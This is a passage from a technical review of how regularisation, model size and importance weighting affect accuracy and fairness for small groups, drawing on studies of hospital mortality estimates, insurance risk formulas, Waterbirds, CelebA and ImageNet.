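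In some tabular tasks, a group's scarcity has little effect on disparities. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes an experiment that removed increasing shares of a disadvantaged group from the training data. Even when the group was absent, the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model found barely changed on most datasets. On two datasets, including the Adult data divided by marital status, it shrank slightly. The simplest explanation is that the groups follow similar patterns, so the model can learn what it needs from everyone else. Another possibility is that the models never learned the group's own pattern, even when its members were present. Repeating the experiment with weaker regularisation would help decide between these explanations.

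### Death rates at small hospitals

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has used a shrinkage model to estimate the death rates it publishes for heart-attack patients at individual hospitals. The model gave each hospital its own effect and assumed that these effects were normally distributed around one national average. This assumption works like an L2 penalty, so it pulled the estimates for hospitals with few patients most strongly towards the average.

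George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested a close equivalent of the model on 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals. They fitted it to two years of records and used it to predict deaths in the following six months. They then looked at the 20% of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack patients, which had each treated at most 23 in three years. These hospitals' patients were older and sicker than average, so George and colleagues matched each patient with five similar ones at high-volume hospitals.

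| Death rate within 30 days | Low-volume hospitals | Similar patients at high-volume hospitals | All patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Predicted with one national average | 23.1% | 21.6% | 12.7% |
| Predicted with an average that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |

The original model's predictions were almost right for high-volume hospitals as a whole, but it predicted too few deaths at low-volume hospitals. Among similar patients, the observed death rate was 8.5 percentage points higher at low-volume hospitals, while the model predicted a difference of only 1.5 points. A patient who relied on the model could have chosen a low-volume hospital without knowing that death rates there were much higher.

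No single small hospital had enough patients to expose the error, but the 747 small hospitals together had 1,302 patients in the test period. George and colleagues corrected most of the error by shrinking each hospital's noisy estimate towards the average for hospitals that treat a similar number of patients. The study shows, on new data, that a penalty hid a real difference between small hospitals and the rest. It does not show that low volume causes deaths, because the matching could not account for unrecorded differences between patients.

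### Health costs and rare conditions

US health insurers receive payments based on a formula that predicts their members' costs. *Exploring the use of machine learning for risk adjustment* (Kan, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2019) compared penalised and ordinary regression for this purpose, using records from 81,106 older patients. The lasso kept 175 of 347 predictors, most of which recorded whether a patient had a particular condition, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. It explained 16.8% of the variation in the next year's costs, compared with 16.3% for ordinary regression. With four years of records and 1,387 predictors, the lasso explained 18.0% and ordinary regression 15.0%.

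The lasso was also more accurate for patients with low predicted costs. In the lowest tenth, it predicted 98% of actual costs, while ordinary regression predicted 43%. However, Kan and colleagues did not report errors for individual conditions. They fitted the lasso with the glmnet package. Under its default scaling, if features are uncorrelated, a condition that affects 1% of patients needs about five times as large an effect to stay in the model as one that affects half of them. Some of the 172 discarded predictors could therefore be rare conditions that do affect costs.

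Existing payment formulas can under-fit rare conditions even without a regularisation penalty, because they group many diagnoses into a limited number of categories. Suppose that 990 patients in a category each cost an extra $5,000 and the other ten, who have a rare disease, each cost an extra $50,000. A formula with one coefficient for the category would add $5,450 for each patient. It would overpay by $450 for each of the 990 and underpay by $44,550 for each of the ten.

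*Development and Assessment of a New Framework for Disease Surveillance* reports this pattern in US insurance data covering 65.9 million people. Models using three different diagnosis groupings all had modest average errors for diagnoses that appeared in at least 1% of yearly records, but often had large errors for rare diagnoses. For diagnoses that appeared less than once in a million yearly records, a more detailed system had average errors 83% smaller than the standard categories did. *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* describes a formula that greatly reduced underpayments for rare conditions and also predicted costs better overall. Neither result isolates the effect of a penalty, but both suggest that coarse categories concealed costs that could be estimated from the data.

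These errors can affect patients as well as insurers. According to *Fair regression for health care spending*, a formula that predicts too little spending for a group leaves its insurer underpaid, and there is evidence that insurers respond by adjusting the drugs and services they offer.

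## Evidence from image classification

The largest reported harm to a small group from regularisation in an image dataset comes from a 2019 experiment with unusually strong penalties. Later work with ordinary penalties found much smaller effects.

### Strong penalties and a misleading cue

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They had built Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, with the background matching the type of bird in 95% of the training images. A network that used only the background would classify all of those images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land, a group of only 56 among the 4,795 images. In CelebA, the smallest group was blond men.

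They first used a standard L2 penalty of 0.0001 and trained the networks until they fitted almost every training image. They then regularised more strongly, either by raising the penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA or by stopping after one epoch. They tested each setting with average-loss training and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average. Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so their examples have more influence on each step. It requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the network later classifies.

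| Dataset and restraint | Average loss: overall, test | Average loss: worst group, training | Average loss: worst group, test | Group DRO: worst group, training | Group DRO: worst group, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
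| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With the standard penalty, the average-loss networks over-fitted the small groups. They correctly classified almost every training image in the worst group, but only 60% of new ones on Waterbirds and 41% on CelebA. With the strong penalty, they under-fitted the small groups, and accuracy in the worst group was only 36% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, even on training images. Training accuracy in the worst group was even lower after a single epoch, but those figures are probably too low because they seem to include predictions from early in the epoch.

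On CelebA, the strong penalty replaced over-fitting of the worst group with under-fitting and hardly changed the group's test accuracy, which fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. The margins of error that Sagawa and colleagues report imply that this group had about 180 test images, so the fall amounts to about six images. The falls on Waterbirds, and the fall to 25.0% on CelebA when training stopped after one epoch, are too large to come from the choice of test images alone.

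Overall accuracy did little to reveal poor performance on the worst group. On CelebA it rose by a point under the strong penalty, so a developer who tuned for average accuracy would have preferred that setting. On Waterbirds it fell under both forms of regularisation, so ordinary tuning would have rejected them. Even so, the Waterbirds network scored a respectable 93.8% after one epoch, while behaving much like one that used only the background, which would score 95% overall and zero on the worst group.

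The results for group DRO suggest that the penalty did not cause the under-fitting by itself. With the same strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 97.5% accuracy on the worst group's training images and 84.6% on new ones. The network could still learn the small group's pattern under this penalty, but average-loss training gave up that pattern to fit the larger groups. Group DRO lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.8 points under stronger regularisation. Under the standard penalty, it did no better than average-loss training on CelebA, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group for group DRO to reduce.

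Even with group DRO and the strong penalty, the model was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, their best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 to that of the largest (about 3,500 images). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

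In a final comparison, they tried three penalties and many stopping points, and kept the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Average-loss training reached 63.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 47.8% in CelebA, only slightly better than with standard settings. Drawing equal numbers of training examples from every group gave 88.0% and 83.3%, and group DRO gave 91.4% and 88.9%. Giving small groups more weight in training helped them far more than changing the penalty.

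These settings are far from ordinary practice. The strong penalties were 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. One epoch of Waterbirds is only 38 training steps, while the standard runs lasted 300 epochs. To keep training stable under the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

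They also defined their groups by a misleading cue, which not every small group has. Even with a cue, early stopping is not always harmful. Their third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the cue was words such as "never". A language model's worst-group accuracy on this task was about 66% whether training stopped after 3 epochs or 20.

An L2 penalty acts on all the weights, whether they serve a misleading cue or a genuine feature. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that heavy weight regularisation therefore suppresses misleading cues but also makes genuine features much harder to learn. On Waterbirds, under average-loss training, heavy regularisation seems to have reduced the model's use of the bird more than its use of the background, since accuracy collapsed on images where the background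 did not match the type of bird.

### Unequal effects across ImageNet classes

Regularisation can also affect some classes much more than others when nobody has built a misleading cue into the data. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained networks on ImageNet with varying amounts of weight decay, dropout and random cropping. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Random cropping trains the network on random parts of each photograph, which regularises it because it can no longer rely on memorising whole images. For weight decay and cropping, they averaged the results of 20 ResNet50 networks at each setting.

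Reducing the smallest permitted crop from the whole photograph to 8% of it raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. Increasing the strength of weight decay or dropout also raised accuracy for some classes and lowered it for others.

To count the affected classes, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that accuracy is higher with the regulariser than without it, separately for each of the 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of classes for which they rejected this hypothesis. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-small are newer types of image network.

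| Network and regulariser | Rejected at 95% confidence | Rejected at 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet50, cropping | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet50, weight decay | 30.3% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, cropping | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, weight decay | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| ViT-small, cropping | 1.0% | 0.7% |

A rejection is evidence that the class did not gain from the regulariser, which is a weaker claim than the paper's description of these classes as negatively affected. The very high figures for ConvNeXt-Tiny suggest that weight decay did little for most classes in that network, not that it harmed a few classes to benefit the rest. However, the test misses cases where every class gains but some gain much more than others.

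As in the pruning experiment, ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so rarity can't be the main cause of the differences between them. The differences are better evidence that no single regularisation strength suits every class. With a smallest crop of 8%, ResNet50 was 77.1% accurate, and the best single setting for all classes gave 77.3%. Choosing the best setting for each class would have given 79.4%. That figure is probably too high, because each class has only 50 test images and some settings may have scored best partly by chance.

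The effects of cropping can carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer to recognise 10,000 classes of plants, animals and other living things. For one class, adding random cropping to the original training cut accuracy from 70% to 30%. This is only one class out of 10,000, so it doesn't show how common such large losses are.

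Exempting the classes that cropping harmed did not protect them. Their accuracy fell just as fast when only the images of the other classes were cropped.

### Ambiguous labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this failure in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. Some random crops of a car show little more than a wheel but keep the label "car". A network trained on them learns to label pictures of wheels as cars, so its accuracy on wheels falls. The solution is to crop the cars less severely, because leaving the wheels uncropped would not remove the misleading pictures of cars.

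Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by finding the 50 classes that the network wrongly predicted more often under strong cropping and choosing a different cropping strength for each. Accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. When they repeated the earlier approach of leaving the harmed classes uncropped, accuracy on those classes was 43.0%. Milder cropping for every class raised their accuracy to 59.1% but lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points.

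Much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several objects, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the predictions with labels that allow several right answers. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy under the strongest cropping, compared with their best setting, fell from 83 to 37. For the 50 classes that had lost most under the official labels, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. In the earlier study, accuracy on barn spiders had fallen from 68% to 46%, making them one of the main examples of harm. With the new labels, the network was most accurate on them under the strongest cropping.

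Some of the harm was real, however. In the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and only 16% were between nearly identical classes.

Rarity may also contribute. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were among the most affected. If the most affected classes are the two lists of 50 that Kirichenko and colleagues analysed, they make up at most 10% of ImageNet, so the smaller classes appear among them at least twice as often as expected by chance. The suggested reason is that cropping makes related classes look more alike, and the model is then more likely to favour the class with more examples.

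These corrections all concern data augmentation, so they do not show how much of weight decay's uneven effect comes from ambiguous labels. Some of it probably does, since human reviewers found similar problems in the ImageNet photographs that pruning affected.

### Ordinary weight decay and demographic groups

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduces the NH-Fair benchmark and tests ordinary penalties more directly. It compares ResNet-18 networks trained with no penalty, with a tuned L2 penalty and with an L1 penalty on seven datasets. The search for weight decay covered values from 0 to 0.01. Each dataset has two groups, and the table shows accuracy for the worse-off group and the gap between the two. For the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the table gives AUC instead, which is the percentage chance that the model scores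 a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Dataset and groups | Worse-off group: none | L2 | L1 | Gap: none | L2 | L1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, gender | 83.7 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| UTKFace, race | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| FairFace, gender | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Facet, gender | 64.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
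| HAM10000, age | 84.9 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 88.3 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Waterbirds, background | 83.4 | 84.2 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

L2 decay made little difference to fairness. The benchmark has four fairness measures for each of seven datasets, and L2 decay changed 21 of these 28 results by less than half a point. The larger changes went in both directions, and none exceeded the spread between repeated runs.

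The L1 penalty widened the gap on four datasets, most of all on Fitz17k, where it also lowered AUC for the worse-off group by more than 8 points. It narrowed the gap on Waterbirds, but probably also because of under-fitting. Overall accuracy there fell from 85.4% to 77.5%, and about 78% of the test images show the same type of bird. A network that predicted that type for every image would be about as accurate and would have no gap between backgrounds.

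These results are reassuring about ordinary L2 penalties only for broad groups, since the smallest group in any of the demographic datasets makes up 24% of the images. Comparing broad groups can also hide a large disparity within them. With L2 decay on Waterbirds, accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between land and water backgrounds overall, but by an average of 33 points for birds of the same type. The network tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so these differences largely cancel out in the overall comparison.

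NH-Fair's model selection also makes harm less likely. It chooses the settings that come closest to the best accuracy observed for each of the two groups, so it would reject a penalty that badly harmed one of them. A developer who tunes for average accuracy could still choose such a penalty.

Network size had no consistent effect on gaps between groups in the benchmark either, across networks with 18 to 101 layers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.2% to 88.5% with the largest network, but it barely changed on several other datasets. Even the smallest of these networks is large, so the comparison provides little evidence about severe limits on capacity.

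### Why the results differ

The studies of L2 penalties tested very different strengths. The two strong penalties in Sagawa and colleagues' main experiment were 0.1 and 1.0, while the largest value in NH-Fair's search was 0.01. These numbers are not exactly comparable, because a penalty's effect on a network also depends on the step size and the length of training. Still, a penalty could do harm at 0.1 or 1.0 and have almost no effect at 0.01 or below.

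Regularisation can also affect small groups more than large ones. The smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' image datasets each made up about 1% of the training data. In the running example, ridge with λ = 100 keeps 50% of the effect for a group of that size and 95% for a group that makes up 24% of the data. A penalty could therefore seriously reduce accuracy for blond men in CelebA without much changing accuracy for men as a whole.

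Results on Waterbirds may not carry over to demographic groups. Many of the fairness methods in NH-Fair improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but few did so on the demographic datasets. The paper concludes that misleading backgrounds may be easier to fix than demographic disparities, and advises caution in using Waterbirds to judge fairness. The harm from strong penalties on Waterbirds may also be unusual, because a model can so easily rely on the background instead of the bird.

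Under-fitting can also occur without a misleading cue. In the CIFAR-10 tests of early stopping, a class with few images lagged behind even though there was no such cue. Pruned CelebA networks missed more blond people in every group, including women. A developer who uses ordinary weight decay and cares about broad groups has little reason to worry. The NH-Fair results don't justify the same confidence for a 1% group, so the developer would need to measure that group's accuracy directly.

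### Bias amplification, capacity and training time

Hall and colleagues varied weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01 on a single dataset, CIFAR-100, and found that both too little and too much increased bias amplification. They randomly split the dataset's 100 classes of small photographs into a positive half and a negative half, then inverted the colours of some images, more often in one half than in the other. The inverted and ordinary images were the two groups. Bias was amplified when the gap in positive rates between these groups was wider in the model's predictions than in the labels.

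Bias amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 0.00052, while accuracy was highest at 0.00019. A developer who tuned for accuracy would therefore have used slightly too little decay to minimise amplification, whereas the usual concern about under-fitting is that developers use too much. Above 0.00052, amplification rose again, and the most heavily regularised networks could amplify bias more than the least regularised ones.

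Amplification also fell and then rose as the network was made deeper or wider. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on features that are easy to extract, such as inversion. They suggest that a large network can learn both the objects and the inversion, and may use the inversion to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so choosing the largest network for its accuracy could also increase amplification. Subramonian and colleagues likewise suggest that an intermediate penalty or training time may avoid amplification.

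Amplification also changed greatly during training. In this experiment, 80% of the negative images and 20% of the positive ones were inverted. The network soon became accurate on images that matched this pattern, but at first it was very inaccurate on the others. Amplification was strongest then and fell as the network learned to recognise the objects. It rose slightly again towards the end, when training switched to its smallest step size. Stopping very early would therefore have left the network with a much larger bias than training for longer.

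The opposite happened when Hall and colleagues swapped the task and the groups, so that the network had to recognise whether an image was inverted and the objects determined the group. Early in training, the difference between groups was smaller in the predictions than in the labels. In another test, they blended two photographs, one determining the right answer and the other the group. Bias amplification was negative when the group photograph was faint and increased steadily once that photograph became the more visible of the two.

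Inverted and ordinary images were equally common, so these experiments test the effect of an easy cue rather than of a small group. They suggest that early stopping and limited capacity do the most harm when a network can recognise a person's group more easily than the right answer. Developers may not know whether this is true of their data, and Hall and colleagues point out that checking may require training a model to predict a sensitive attribute, which many developers would rather avoid.

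## When weak regularisation harms small groups

A model can correctly classify every training example from a small group and still misclassify most new members of that group. In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, networks trained to minimise average loss had much the same problem under the standard regularisation penalty, so an even weaker penalty would probably not have helped.

### Model size and the worst-off group

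In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models make this problem worse. They used the same two datasets but divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so every group counted equally in training. On CelebA they trained ResNet10, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they fitted unpenalised logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed image network.

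| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average error, so a developer who chose model size by average error would have picked a model that performed poorly on the small groups.

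When Sagawa and colleagues minimised the average loss instead of giving small groups more weight, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the size of the model. Extra capacity therefore cancelled the benefit of the added weight, but did not make ordinary training worse for the small groups.

### Why memorising exceptions can be cheaper

An overparameterised model can reach zero training error in many ways, and training tends to find solutions with small weights. Sagawa and colleagues explain their results by comparing the squared weight norm (the sum of the squared weights) of two solutions with zero training error.

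In their simplified linear model, each example has a true feature, a misleading cue and many noise features, whose values differ between examples. By putting weight on one training example's noise, the model can correct its score for that example without changing its other predictions. This memorisation doesn't improve predictions for new members of the group, because their noise is different.

Suppose the cue is wrong for 100 of 10,000 training examples. The model must give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. If v is the squared length of each example's noise, changing one score by k adds k²/v to the squared norm.

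With a weight of 1 on the cue, 9,900 examples already have a correct score of 1, and the 100 exceptions have a score of −1. Each exception needs a change of 2, which adds 4/v to the squared norm of the weights, so memorising all of them adds 400/v. Suppose that the true feature is noisy enough to misclassify 16% of examples. Even with the best weight on that feature, correcting all the scores that fall short of 1 adds about 4,600/v. These totals leave out the weight on the cue or the true feature itself, which adds at most 1. The solution that uses the cue has a much smaller norm, but it fails on new examples for which the cue is wrong.

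Sagawa and colleagues proved a more general version. If n is the number of training examples and n_min the number of exceptions, then for some positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃,

squared norm using the cue ≤ c₁ + c₂·n_min/v,

squared norm using the true feature ≥ c₃·n/v.

The harm therefore occurs only if the majority is large enough and the cue is less noisy than the true feature. In the example above, the cue would lose its advantage if exceptions made up more than about 13% of the data.

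Their main theorem covers an extreme case where at most one in 2,001 examples contradicts the cue and the cue has almost no noise. A sufficiently overparameterised model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of some group, but a weighted model without the noise features can keep every group's error below a quarter.

Simulations showed the same effect under milder conditions. With 3,000 training examples, 10% of them exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. Increasing model size was no longer harmful when exceptions were as common as other examples, when the cue was noisier than the true feature, or when the cue carried no information.

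If this explanation is right, discarding majority examples should also help, because a model using the true feature then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted model. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

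The theory applies only when there is a misleading cue, but over-fitting can also harm a small group without one, because estimates from few examples are unstable. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour a misleading cue because the true feature is complicated, not because it is noisy.

### Why extra weight on the minority wears off

Importance weighting multiplies the loss of some examples by a constant. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs.

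The logistic loss explains why. When an example has a large score s in the correct direction, its loss is approximately e^(−s). Giving it a weight of w changes this to

w·e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as raising the required score by ln 256, or about 5.5. If a model can separate the classes perfectly and has no penalty, it can always reduce the loss by making all its scores larger. A difference of 5.5 matters when typical scores are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 100. In a linear model, the boundary eventually depends only on where the training examples lie, not on their weights.

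An L2 penalty stops the scores from growing without limit, so the importance weights continue to affect the trained model. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty of 0.001 restored some of this effect, but dropout, which does not penalise large parameters, did not.

The running example shows the same interaction in a model that cannot memorise individuals. Without a penalty, weighting has no effect on the minority term b, which equals the observed difference d whether each minority member counts once or ten times. With λ = 100, counting each of them ten times raises the effective size m from 99 to 908, which raises b from 50% of d to 90%.

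Byrd and Lipton object that this makes the effect of the weights depend on the penalty strength, which developers choose for other reasons. A developer who doubles a group's weight cannot know how much difference it will make without knowing the penalty strength.

The L2 penalty also does little for the worst group unless training is weighted. Sagawa and colleagues varied the penalty in large logistic regressions from one billionth to 100, and models trained to minimise average loss did badly on the worst group at every strength. With weighted training, the worst group did best when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, although this raised average error.

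The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade, because the gradient shrinks as the scores grow. In one test, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so weighting may work well in short training runs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect performance on new data when training ends after a finite number of steps.

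Long training can reverse the early gain from balancing classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) gave the rarer class more weight, or sampled it more often, on CelebA and a collection of online comments. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, and ended up no better than without balancing. They attribute this to over-fitting the smallest group, whose few examples were repeated many times in training. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent most of the damage. Ordinary practice may also be less risky, because they trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual.

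### A fairness term that switches itself off

Fitting the training data perfectly can also prevent fairness-specific training methods from working. MinDiff, part of Google's TensorFlow software, adds a term to the loss that measures how far apart a network's outputs are for positively labelled people in two groups. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) used MinDiff to try to narrow the gap between the shares of blond men and blond women in CelebA that networks failed to identify as blond.

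In a network too small to fit the training data, MinDiff reduced this gap on new images from 49 to 37 percentage points. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points. Once that network had fitted every training image, it missed no blond people of either sex in the training data, so the fairness term had nothing left to reduce.

Regularisation kept the fairness term active. Veldanda and colleagues tested weight decay, early stopping and flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a chosen floor. They then set separate cut-offs for men and women to keep the gap to at most 10 points, and compared total error. Of the three networks in the table, only the one of width 5 is too small to fit all the training data.

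| Training method | Error, width 5 | Error, width 19 | Error, width 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fairness term | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| MinDiff alone | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| With weight decay of 0.001 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| With weight decay of 0.1 | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| With early stopping | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| With flooding | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

With early stopping or flooding, the largest network did better than any of the smaller ones. But the stronger weight decay helped at width 19 and hurt at width 64, so more regularisation was not always better. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked best, and flooding helped only a little.

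### Conflicting results on model size

Other experiments have found that larger models do not harm small groups and can even help them. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of many sizes to minimise average loss in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Worst-group error never rose noticeably with size. On Waterbirds, replacing a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a pre-trained ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. For networks trained from scratch, worst-group error neither improved nor worsened with size.

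These results mostly agree with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that model size did little harm under average-loss training. The harm appeared when they weighted the groups. A developer who doesn't know which examples belong to which group cannot weight the groups, so Pham and colleagues' advice to use larger pre-trained models is reasonable in that case.

However, larger networks do not always do worse when weighting is used. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks with between 3 million and 101 million parameters. With a suitable method of balancing the classes, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among those that fitted all the training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or reduced it. Pre-training may explain part of the contrast with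 the earlier CelebA result, since a pre-trained network already has useful features and can rely less on a cue.

In theory, whether overparameterisation harms a minority group depends on the model. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied two groups with similar inputs but different relationships between inputs and outcomes. They conclude that overparameterisation always improves performance for the minority in regression on random features, but they found that it made predictions for the minority worse in ordinary linear regression with little noise. They set the linear model aside partly because it disagreed with experiments, so the random-features result is not independent evidence that larger models help.

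The newest comparison suggests that model size matters less than training data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify images by matching them to written descriptions. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But among models that differed only in size, the larger ones were 0.6 points worse on average. The correlation probably arose because larger models tend to have better training data. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, larger models were 4.2 points worse on average, though they did better about as often as worse.

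These models were not trained on the benchmarks, so they could not have memorised the benchmarks' exceptions. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about over-fitting, but it shows that a larger model can be better on average without being better for the worst-off group.

Relying on a misleading cue can also lower a model's average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a cue and its loss on new data of the same kind. A developer who tunes the regularisation penalty to minimise average loss may therefore end up with a model that still relies partly on the cue, whether the model is large or small.

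### Limiting weak features

Over-fitting can also come from many features that each weakly predict the outcome. Leino and colleagues found that such features can make logistic regression predict one class too often when data are scarce. They tested three remedies: an L1 penalty, keeping only the features with the strongest influence in each direction, and removing features until equal numbers pointed towards each class. The table shows how far the predicted share of the more common class differed from its true share. It omits the third remedy, which usually made little difference.

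| Data | Excess: no limit | Excess: L1 | Excess: strongest features only | Accuracy: no limit | Accuracy: L1 | Accuracy: strongest features only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prostate | 47.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 71.3% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 33.0 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 17.4 | 17.0 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 64.5% | 58.7% |
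| Simulated | 24.1 | 5.7 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 71.4% | 74.8% |

The L1 penalty reduced the excess on the prostate data and raised accuracy by almost 19 points, but on the colon data it raised the excess to 35.5 points. The more common class made up 64.5% of the colon cases, so the penalised model must have predicted that class for every case. This is extreme under-fitting, even though accuracy rose.

Leino and colleagues measured disparities between classes, not demographic groups. Removing weak features would help a demographic group only if those features were causing its errors. If they were instead the only features that described the group's own pattern, removing them would harm the group.

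### Checking the training set

A developer can often tell under-fitting from over-fitting by measuring the model's accuracy on the small group in both the training data and held-out data. Low training accuracy suggests under-fitting, while high training accuracy with much lower held-out accuracy suggests over-fitting. In the running example, ridge with λ = 100 gives predictions that are on average 5 points too low for the minority members in the training data, so a developer can detect the under-fitting without new data.

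The developer should measure training accuracy after training has finished, with dropout and random cropping switched off. Otherwise the measured accuracy may be too low and look like under-fitting. The held-out examples should come from the same population as the training data, because a change in population can also lower accuracy.

Low training accuracy can also mean that the group's outcomes are hard to predict from the available features. Refitting the model with a weaker penalty helps to distinguish this from under-fitting. If accuracy for the group rises on both training and held-out data, the original penalty was causing under-fitting. If it rises only on the training data, the model is probably memorising noise. A model can also under-fit and over-fit the same group, as the width-1 CelebA network may have done, with a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new images.

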